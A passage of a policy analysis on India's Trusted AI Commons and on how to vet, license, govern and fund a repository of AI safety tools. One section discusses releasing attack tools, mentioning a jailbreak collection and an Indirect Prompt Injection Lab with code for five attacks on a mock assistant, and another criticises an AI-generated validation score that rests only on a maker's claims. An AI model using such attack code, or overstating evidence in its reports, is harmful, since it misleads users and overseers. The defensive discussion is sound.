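The figures for the declaration come from the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). CPPR had counted 91 endorsers, one fewer than the ministry. The same 22 countries may have endorsed both the framework and the guidance note, since both came from the same working group, or one of the two accounts may give the number for the wrong document.

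Governments that endorsed the declaration committed to very little. They recognised that the Commons is being developed and called it voluntary and non-binding, but they didn't promise to contribute tools, pay for the secretariat or use anything in the collection. The 22 countries that support the framework itself have gone further, although their support is also voluntary. They include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK.

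Nigeria endorsed the framework but does not appear on the ministry's list for the declaration, so the smaller group is not a subset of the larger one. The United States endorsed the declaration but not the framework. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it continues to oppose formal global governance of AI. The absence of the United States from the framework is a political setback for India, but it may matter less for the contents of the repository. American companies and universities can share their tools without their government's endorsement, and Ravindran reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea.

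That support has not yet required anything of the companies. None of them belonged to the working group, which consisted of countries and international organisations. A company would better show its commitment by sharing a good test that it had used on its own models.

Ravindran explains that the guidance note, unlike the repository, identifies issues for governments to consider, including computing resources, training and regulation, and leaves the answers to them. He believes that almost none of the supporting countries would have accepted anything prescriptive, and that nobody had really produced such a document before. The latter claim seems overstated, since UNESCO's member states adopted a detailed recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, though Ravindran's note drew heavily on people from developing countries.

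### What the Commons has delivered

The first practical step came on 17 February 2026, when the OECD and the summit's organisers gave people anywhere until 31 March to submit open-source tools for assessing and monitoring AI. Their partners were ROOST, the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit Mozilla and the French developer Mistral AI. The organisers promised to feature selected tools in the OECD's catalogue and to use the submissions in shaping the Commons. Three days later, GPAI (2026) listed the call for tools and the contribution to the Commons among its members' priorities.

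It is hard to tell from the catalogue what the call produced. Several entries added in October and November are open-source tools of the kind the organisers wanted, but none has a label linking it to the call. People who submitted a tool in March would have good reason to ask what happened to it, particularly if the organisers want them to contribute again.

In June, Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough money to develop tools itself, so for now it would gather other people's work and make it easier to find. His team had begun collecting resources, and he expected an announcement soon. He hoped that once people found the repository useful, money would follow for research on the gaps it revealed. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no public launch.

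The plan has therefore shrunk considerably since India proposed a common funding facility. A general shortage of money for AI can't explain this, because the summit attracted announcements of $250 billion in AI-related investment, according to CPPR. A repository of the size described in the last section would cost $200,000 a year, less than a millionth of that sum. But investors fund projects such as data centres because they expect a return, and keeping a list of safety tests up to date earns little.

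The OECD has agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in its catalogue. This should help people find them, but it could also make the supply of tools look larger than it is. The same tool could enter the OECD's catalogue through the call, appear in the Commons, and then be highlighted by the OECD as a Commons resource, so it would be announced three times without being improved. The Commons will add the most if it finds tools that the OECD has missed, such as a hospital's test in Tamil or Swahili that only the hospital knows about.

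The Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, a less official result of the summit, may help with that. It brings together research institutes and civil society groups that work mainly in developing countries. Ravindran is involved in it, and the IndiaAI Mission approves of it, though no country backs it. Its members are more likely than a secretariat in Delhi to know what a nurse in a rural clinic would ask an AI assistant.

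India's own safety institutions are also unfinished. In October the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer said that the mission had 13 projects in its programme for safe and trusted AI and intended to add more once the government had formally set up India's AI Safety Institute. At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" (Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026)). If he is right, India would host the world's shared collection but depend on other countries for much of its contents.

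Partnership on AI may track this work from outside India. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it promises to follow up the commitments made at each AI summit and to report how far governments and companies have carried them out. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, which gives India a natural deadline for showing results.

### Repository diplomacy

In *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, Leiden University researcher Basu (March 2026) offers an explanation for why India keeps proposing such collections, and calls the practice "repository diplomacy". The AI commons fits this pattern. India also launched a repository of digital public infrastructure, such as payment and identity systems, during its G20 presidency, and it has promoted a portal at the United Nations where countries can exchange information on cybersecurity.

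Basu argues that a repository lets India lead developing countries without taking sides. The United States, the European Union, China and Russia disagree about how to govern technology, and India needs to work with all of them. A firm position on regulation could offend a partner and limit what India does at home, while almost nobody objects to a collection of useful documents. This explains the Commons' wide support well, since a proposal that 90 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, can recognise within weeks is unlikely to require much of any of them.

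A regulator who finds a good test in the repository benefits from it even if India's diplomats mainly wanted prestige. But motives do affect how well the repository is maintained, because a government gets most of the diplomatic credit when it announces a repository and very little for repairing broken links years later. The lack of a development budget so soon after the summit is consistent with this incentive, though governments neglect maintenance for many other reasons.

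More importantly, Basu argues that a list of best practices does not provide the technology, infrastructure or money that a country needs to follow them, and that it can distract governments from negotiating over those. If each entry describes only benefits, countries may also adopt systems that are wasteful or violate people's rights. Basu therefore wants any such repository to publish difficulties and criticisms alongside successes.

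The declaration describes the Trusted AI Commons and India's collection of AI applications, the Global AI Impact Commons, as two projects, though Basu's article treats them as more or less one. The Global AI Impact Commons is for successful uses of AI, such as a system that helps schools teach reading. Basu's warning applies most directly to this project, because a government that presents its own welfare system as a success has a strong incentive to leave out the people the system failed.

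Still, safety tools can spread a questionable judgement as easily as an application can. Suppose a country submits a test that counts any answer to a teenager about contraception as harmful. A clinic elsewhere that used the test without reading its rules would choose the assistant that refuses these questions most often. If its younger patients then stopped asking, the clinic might never learn why. Publishing criticism with each entry would also help here, since a doctor from another country could explain which answers the test counts as harmful.

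#### Access and capacity

CPPR values the Commons mainly because access itself builds capacity, but it doubts that voluntary schemes can do enough. It points out that the Commons imposes no duties or liability and does not require anyone to audit the systems people use. It also notes that civil society groups had no platform at the summit comparable to those for heads of state and chief executives, so the people whom AI might harm had little influence over the result.

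These are good reasons not to treat the Commons as regulation, but making it compulsory would probably have ended it. If Ravindran is right that countries would have rejected even a prescriptive guidance note, they would have been even less likely to accept binding audits. The duty to test a medical assistant has to come from national law or from the clinic that buys the assistant. The Commons can make this testing easier, and a government might be more willing to require it if its hospitals already had the tools.

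How much access to a tool helps depends on what the user lacks. When the OECD and its partners launched the call for tools, they compared it to the open-source antivirus programs that made early personal computers safer for people without technical knowledge. The comparison is too optimistic, because an antivirus program can recognise the same malicious file anywhere without its owner understanding how, whereas a test of medical answers needs local adaptation and a pharmacist to grade it. Downloading such a test helps most where a hospital has the pharmacist but no test.

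India provides mixed evidence on whether access to safety tools turns users into makers. Safety benchmarks from other countries have been freely available for years, yet Vatsa still complained that India had none of its own. So access alone does not seem to have been enough, at least not quickly. But one of the OECD's entries from November, which the catalogue lists as Indian, suggests that access can help. RAIL-HH-10K contains 10,000 examples that pair a harmful response with a safe one, with scores for eight qualities such as fairness and privacy. Its developers built it from a dataset that Anthropic had published. The new dataset also inherits the older one's conversations, which people in the United States wrote for an American company, so it may not cover what worries an Indian patient.

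#### Who benefits from what people contribute

A commons in the usual sense has people who look after it and decide how others may use it, as villagers do with a shared pasture. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue that creating one takes more than open access, because contributors also need a say in how the resource develops and should receive some of its value. They warn that otherwise poorer countries may put work into shared collections that mainly benefit the largest AI companies.

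Suppose a hospital in Kenya contributes 500 real patient questions in Swahili, with a pharmacist's verdict on each answer. An AI company downloads them for free, trains its model on them, and sells the hospital a subscription to the improved assistant. The patients may well get better advice, which is an important benefit. But the hospital has paid twice, once for the pharmacist's time and once for the subscription, and it can no longer use its questions to test that company's model, because the model has learned the answers.

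Chandrasekhar and Ávila point to newer licences that require anyone who reuses a dataset to contribute either money for its upkeep or access to infrastructure. Under such a licence, the Commons could let hospitals and regulators use the Swahili questions free of charge and require companies above a certain size to help pay for new ones. But companies might avoid the dataset altogether, and then their assistants would remain bad at Swahili. A modest fee would probably not deter a company that wants to sell to Kenyan hospitals, since collecting 500 good questions itself would cost more.

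Contributions of this kind would also help with the weakest point in Ravindran's plan, which is that he expects people to use the Commons before funders pay for the missing tools. A regulator who searches an unfunded repository for a Swahili dose test and finds only English ones will not come back, and so will not help show that the repository is useful. India could avoid this by paying for a few tests that people in developing countries have already asked for and having them ready when it opens the Commons.

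## Building and judging a repository that developers can rely on

A few good tests would bring people to a new repository, but they would soon lose trust in it if its other tools didn't work. Some governments and international organisations have already published tools that contain doubtful methods.

### Doubtful methods in official tools

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), from the US non-profit World Privacy Forum, examined 18 "AI governance tools" published by public bodies, including guidance, questionnaires and software. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised.

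One of these methods is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators adopted in 1978 to help detect discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. Regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, although a smaller gap can also count and a larger one may not. Programmers have built this threshold into general fairness software, and people apply the threshold in other countries and to decisions unrelated to jobs.

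Suppose the clinic's assistant recognises 90 per cent of the emergencies that patients describe in English and 75 per cent of those they describe in Polish. The ratio of the two rates is 0.83, so the assistant passes. But it misses 25 of every 100 emergencies described in Polish and only 10 of every 100 described in English.

The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's decision. Kaye and Dixon explain that both approximate a complex model with a simpler one, so the explanations can mislead. LIME also relies on random samples, so running it twice on the same decision can produce two different explanations. In a survey Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the numbers meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

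The 39 per cent measures how far disputed methods had spread, not how many tools failed. Chile's purchasing rules are among the seven tools counted because they mention that LIME could be used, and a US government framework is included because it gives IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit as an example. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reported that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Eighteen tools are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole field. Still, a public body's name on a tool clearly did not mean that someone had checked whether its methods suited the use it recommended.

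### What the OECD changed

The OECD's catalogue was one of the seven and had 15 affected entries. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool. Perset added that the OECD was working on a way for people to report problems.

Two years later, the description in the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* entry still presented the toolkit as suitable for finance, personnel management, healthcare and education, without mentioning the limits of the four-fifths rule. No user had added an account of using it. The SHAP page in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* shows 18,717 citations and 11,500 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. Neither figure is a good guide to quality. For example, a paper that criticises SHAP also adds a citation.

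The catalogue has since begun to display a "validation score". The OECD's *explainX/explainx* entry, which a program added in September 2026, gives a score of 4 out of 5 to a toolkit for explaining models' decisions. The accompanying AI-written analysis bases its case for the toolkit's relevance to explainability and fairness on the toolkit's own descriptions, and reports no test of whether its explanations are correct. An engineer in a hurry could mistake the score for a measure of how well the toolkit works. The OECD's *Information Transparency Disclosures* page warns that the OECD does not independently verify what contributors submit.

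Some newer descriptions are more careful. The OECD notes that a record-keeping product for Korean law does not certify compliance. It also notes that a checklist uses a security organisation's list of risks but is not endorsed by that organisation. Each warning takes one sentence and could prevent serious misunderstandings.

Dixon told VentureBeat (*Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*) that the field had no established requirements for checking the quality of such tools. Developers of a repository therefore have to set their own requirements, starting with what to include.

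### How much to include

A broad collection helps people discover tools they didn't know to look for and shows where tools are missing, but a narrow one is easier to keep accurate. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose starting narrow, with a hub of security tools and guidance that one person or a small team could begin by choosing resources practitioners already use. The hub would link to existing databases of attacks instead of copying them, and a short "Start here" section would help software developers who aren't security specialists.

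The experts consulted, more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, ranked this hub first for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in their ten most important priorities. They seem to have considered it a cheap improvement more than an essential one.

Tamponi and colleagues would organise their European repository by risk and field of use. It would list recommended practices for each risk, along with their limitations, and show which benchmarks suit which tasks. It would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under official supervision in close to real conditions. Tamponi and colleagues consider the OECD's catalogue a useful foundation, but think it is out of date and not designed to account for differences between settings.

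The clinic would find 30 tested tools for medical assistants more useful than 1,000 tools for every purpose. The maintainers could keep one advantage of a broad collection by separately listing the hazards for which they had found no good tool. They can expand the repository to another field once they have someone who understands it.

### What each entry should contain

The catalogue's original design, in the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), has useful fields for a tool's maturity, how its makers keep it up to date and what resources it needs. It also has a field for expected benefits, but none for measured effectiveness, known failures or the languages the tool has been tested in. The OECD's *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics* form limits the short description to 80 words, which leaves little room for this information.

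Kaye and Dixon would add the intended context, evidence of validity, user reviews, the cost of testing, a data policy and a notice of conflicts of interest. Gekker and colleagues suggest a short note in the form "best for X, not for Y" and the date of the last review. Basu advises collections of AI applications to record difficulties as well as successes, and this advice applies to safety tools too.

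The following entry, for an invented filter that checks an assistant's answers before patients see them, combines these suggestions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Medicine Answer Filter 2.3, released 14 September 2026 |
| Purpose | Reads a patient's question and the assistant's complete answer, and blocks answers that could injure someone who relied on them |
| Best for | Written questions about common medicines at UK clinics |
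| Not for | Hospital wards, cancer drugs or users who deliberately try to get past it |
| Maker and interests | A software company that sells support for the filter |
| Who tested it | Two pharmacists and an engineer, whom the repository chose and paid, in October 2026 |
| Harmful answers caught | 360 of 400, or 90 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: about 87 to 93) |
| Harmless answers blocked | 50 of 5,000, or 1 per cent |
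| Known failures | Caught none of 20 adult doses intended for a child nobody had mentioned; missed 12 of 80 wrong doses of drugs under brand names; sometimes blocks correct advice about overdoses |
| Languages | Tested only in English; untested in all others, including Welsh, Polish and Urdu, and in messages that mix languages |
| What it needs | An engineer for about three days, a server with one AI chip, and a pharmacist to check a local sample |
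| Data | Runs on the clinic's own server and sends nothing to the maker |
| Licence | Anyone may use and change the code and model, with credit; only approved testers may see the test answers |
| Users' experience | One clinic network uses it for all answers about medicines; another stopped after three weeks because it blocked too many answers about epilepsy drugs |
| Reviews | Last: 3 November 2026; next: May 2027 |
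| Reporting faults | A public list, with two faults unresolved, and a private address for security flaws |

The filter's known failures matter more to the clinic than its overall catch rate of 90 per cent. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes five harmful answers a month, and two of them give adult doses for a child nobody has mentioned. The filter misses both. It caught 360 of the 380 other harmful answers in the test, so it should miss about 0.16 of the remaining three. About 2.2 harmful answers a month then reach patients, which is more than twice the clinic's limit. The overall rate would suggest only 0.5.

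If the clinic's question about who will take the medicine prevents those two errors, the filter will let through only about one harmful answer every six months.

A tool's maker has little reason to advertise its failures, so the repository's maintainers should not leave the field for known failures to the maker alone. They can refuse to publish an entry until someone has filled in that field, even if only with "nobody has looked for failures". Readers can then distinguish a tool nobody has examined for failures from one that survived a serious attempt to break it.

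### Vetting entries and validating tools

A maintainer can vet a tool quickly by checking that it exists, works roughly as described, has a licence and comes from the people named as its makers. Without this check, the collection will grow faster but fill up with advertisements and abandoned projects. Requiring a panel of experts to approve every entry will keep out more bad tools, but a useful one could wait months. A single maintainer's check is a sensible compromise for most entries, as long as nobody presents it as a test of the tool.

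Validation takes much longer, because someone has to run the tool on cases its maker didn't choose. Gekker and colleagues would validate only a few high-impact tools, if money allows. Other entries could carry labels such as "maintainer reviewed", "commonly used" or "benchmarked". "Commonly used" seems a bad choice given what happened with SHAP. It would be safer to state how many organisations use the tool and for what, so that readers don't take its popularity as proof that it works.

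Kaye and Dixon recommend that validation include deliberate attempts to make a tool fail. An early attack on SHAP and LIME did this and showed that the two tools did not fulfil their stated purpose. To test the filter, a pharmacist could rewrite harmful answers it had caught, using brand names, unusual units or a reassuring tone, and record which versions got through.

The maker should not choose the tester. Suppose a bad filter has a one in five chance of passing any single test, and its maker pays for three independent tests and publishes only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is

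$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488,$$

or almost an even chance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a solution to the same problem in audits of AI systems. A US federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies itself. The proposal concerns auditors, not a collection of tools, but a repository could assign testers in the same way and publish every result, including those that the maker dislikes.

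Testers can also have financial interests. *AI Security Priorities* has several authors who work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. RAND, the research organisation that managed the paper's review, fully disclosed these interests to the reviewers before they started and asked them to check whether the methods or recommendations favoured the companies. A repository could disclose the maker's financial interests to testers, and the testers' interests to readers.

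### New versions, warnings and removal

If the filter's maker releases version 2.4, the entry should still show the October result beside version 2.3 and mark the new version as untested. A small change to the screen design may need only a quick check. A retrained model needs a new test, because it could catch more wrong doses overall but miss some that the old one caught.

Tools also go out of date at different speeds. Tamponi and colleagues cite research suggesting that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, whereas a good checklist for interviewing patients may stay useful for years. The maintainers could review filters and benchmarks every six months and most written guidance once a year. If they miss a review, the entry should automatically show that the review is overdue.

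A repository should keep retired entries online, below the current ones in search results, with the reason for each retirement and the name of any replacement. The OECD deletes old entries, which keeps its catalogue tidy, but a clinic that installed a tool in 2024 may return to find no page and no explanation. Gekker and colleagues would mark outdated tools instead of deleting them.

Dangerous faults need a faster response. If a hospital reports that the filter has started approving tenfold overdoses, the maintainers should post a warning and email everyone who has asked for updates the same day, then investigate. A false alarm would be unfair to the maker and might lead some clinics to switch off the filter needlessly. But those clinics could use their approved leaflets for a few days, and the maintainers could publish a correction just as prominently.

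### Tools that could help attackers

Even if only vetted testers can use a collection of new jailbreaks, its public entry can describe which systems it tests, how well it works and who may apply for access. That would let developers know the test exists without revealing much to attackers.

To decide how much to release, the maintainers should ask what an attacker would gain that isn't already available. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab in the OECD's catalogue includes publicly available code for five attacks on a mock assistant. This seems reasonable because the attacks are few, the target is artificial, and developers need the details to test their own defences. The case for release would be weaker for thousands of working attacks on a current model.

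For restricted tools, the repository needs someone to approve applicants, keep a record of access and reconsider the restriction at each review. Approval should not depend on an applicant's fame or size. If only large AI companies qualified, the ten-person firm that adapts the clinic's model could not run the tests its customers need.

### Licences

Listing a tool does not give anyone permission to use it. The OECD states in its disclosures that it cannot grant rights to the material in its catalogue, so a clinic has to check the maker's terms. These can differ for the code, the model and the test data, so an entry should list the terms for each.

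A permissive licence usually makes adoption easiest because it lets anyone use and change the tool, including in a commercial product. A "share-alike" licence requires people who distribute an altered version to share it on the same terms. This makes improvements more likely to return to the collection, but some companies will avoid tools licensed this way. A non-commercial licence could exclude the software firm that a clinic pays to install the tool, even though the licence may seem suitable for the clinic itself.

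A permissive licence is best for most safety code, because the aim is for as many developers as possible to use it. Patients' questions should have stricter terms, even with the names removed, because a company could train on them or identify a patient by combining them with other records.

### Who decides

The people who run a repository must be able to publish a bad result about a powerful contributor's tool. VentureBeat notes that Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the tools and techniques that the World Privacy Forum criticised, while building many of the systems that such tools measure. Excluding their engineers would make the tools worse, because their knowledge is valuable. But a company's employees should not vote on entries from their own company or its direct competitors.

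Tamponi and colleagues would put Europe's official standards bodies in charge of the repository, which would connect it to the law. Because these bodies work slowly, the proposal would also let companies suggest new methods and share experience before the next official update. These suggestions would be informative only, but the standards bodies could use them to see which practices need revising. The suggestions would need clear labels, or a company might mistake a competitor's suggestion for official advice.

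The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors under direct government oversight. It argues that recent US Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress needs to ensure that the agencies can still oversee private auditors. That is also a reason to protect a repository from political pressure. A non-profit with a mixed board could run the repository day to day, while a government partly funds it and publishes an annual review.

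Buyers should also have a say. Interviewed in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), Kaye praised Chile's approach to buying AI, in which public agencies tell suppliers how to measure properties such as fairness. Clinics could similarly help decide which errors a medical filter's test must cover. Otherwise, its makers may concentrate on errors that are easy to detect.

### What upkeep costs

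Suppose a repository has 1,000 entries and its staff review each one twice a year, taking three hours each time. The work takes

$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 3 = 6{,}000 \text{ hours a year}.$$

The reviews require three and a half full-time employees, if each works about 1,700 hours a year. At $100,000 each, including overheads, they cost about $350,000 a year. In three hours, a reviewer can install a tool, run its examples, read recent fault reports and write to the maker, but can't test the tool on new data.

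New entries also need vetting. The OECD added 14 in nine days of November 2026. At that rate, a repository would receive about 570 a year, and vetting each for three hours would require another full-time person.

The maintainers can reduce this workload by reserving the most thorough reviews for tools that could do the most harm if they failed. Suppose they give 200 safety-critical entries two three-hour reviews a year, and the other 800 a single one-hour review. That takes 2,000 hours instead of 6,000. If independently testing one tool takes 100 hours, they could use the 4,000 hours saved to run 40 tests a year. This is probably a better use of the same staff, although faults in the less important entries would go unnoticed for longer.

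AI agents could do some of the routine work by installing each tool, running its examples and reporting what no longer works. Running a filter on doses known to be wrong, for example, produces useful evidence. But a score that an agent bases only on the maker's description, as in the explainX entry, provides no such evidence and may make an untested tool look better than it is.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests funding its clearinghouse through opt-in fees from industry. Other companies could still use a repository without paying, but charging every contributor would discourage small groups, such as three pharmacists who want to share a good test. The fairest arrangement would probably let everyone list and read entries for free, collect annual contributions from large companies that use the tools, and use public money for tests that no company wants to fund. The money should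 go into a common fund so that no funder can withdraw support for a test after seeing its result.

Whatever the source of funding, the repository should have enough for several years of upkeep before it opens. Gekker and colleagues recommend adding training, software integrations and more thorough validation only once there is demand and enough staff. A budget of $200,000 a year could support two people. If they did nothing else, they could review about 570 entries twice a year, at three hours per review. With a collection of 200, they would also have time to answer questions and run some tests.

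### Measuring whether anyone benefits

Page views are easy to count but are a poor measure of safety. A tool's page may get thousands of visits because someone has found a serious fault in the tool, or because its instructions are so confusing that people have to reread them. A single visit could do more for patients than all of those if it leads an engineer to install a good filter at 50 clinics.

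Entry counts are a worse measure because they give maintainers a reason to accept weak tools and keep old ones. If staff add 500 untested entries, the total grows, but users take longer to find a good tool and each entry gets less attention.

The repository's maintainers could ask people who download a tool whether they still use it three months later and, if not, why they stopped. They could also record how many faults users report, how long repairs take and which searches lead to no suitable tool. A rise in reported faults may be a good sign if more people are using the tools and examining them closely.

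Interviews can reveal problems that none of these figures would. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* series found that officials in Chile were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against discriminatory effects when using the government's template for buying AI. Download counts would not have shown this. Interviewing pharmacists about the clinic's filter might similarly reveal that they had stopped reading the answers it blocked because there were too many.

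### A checklist for developers and funders

A developer can do most of these checks in an afternoon. A funder should do all of them before paying for a repository, and again every year.

1. **Open ten entries at random.** Check that the links work and that someone has reviewed each entry within the promised period. If one entry in five is out of date, the chance of finding at least one among the ten is about 89 per cent.
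2. **Look up a tool with a fault you already know about.** If the entry doesn't mention the fault, assume that other entries have similar gaps.
3. **Find out who tested a tool you might use.** Check who chose and paid the testers, which version they used, and whether their cases resemble yours.
4. **Look for bad results.** A collection in which every tool succeeds has probably left out the failures.
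5. **Find a retired tool.** Its page should explain what went wrong and what to use instead.
6. **Report a small error.** Note how long it takes to get an answer and a correction.
7. **Ask who can publish a warning when a tool's maker objects.** That person should not depend on the maker for money or a job.
8. **Divide the hours budgeted for reviews by the number of entries.** If the result is 20 minutes a year, the staff can check links and dates, but not whether the tools still work.
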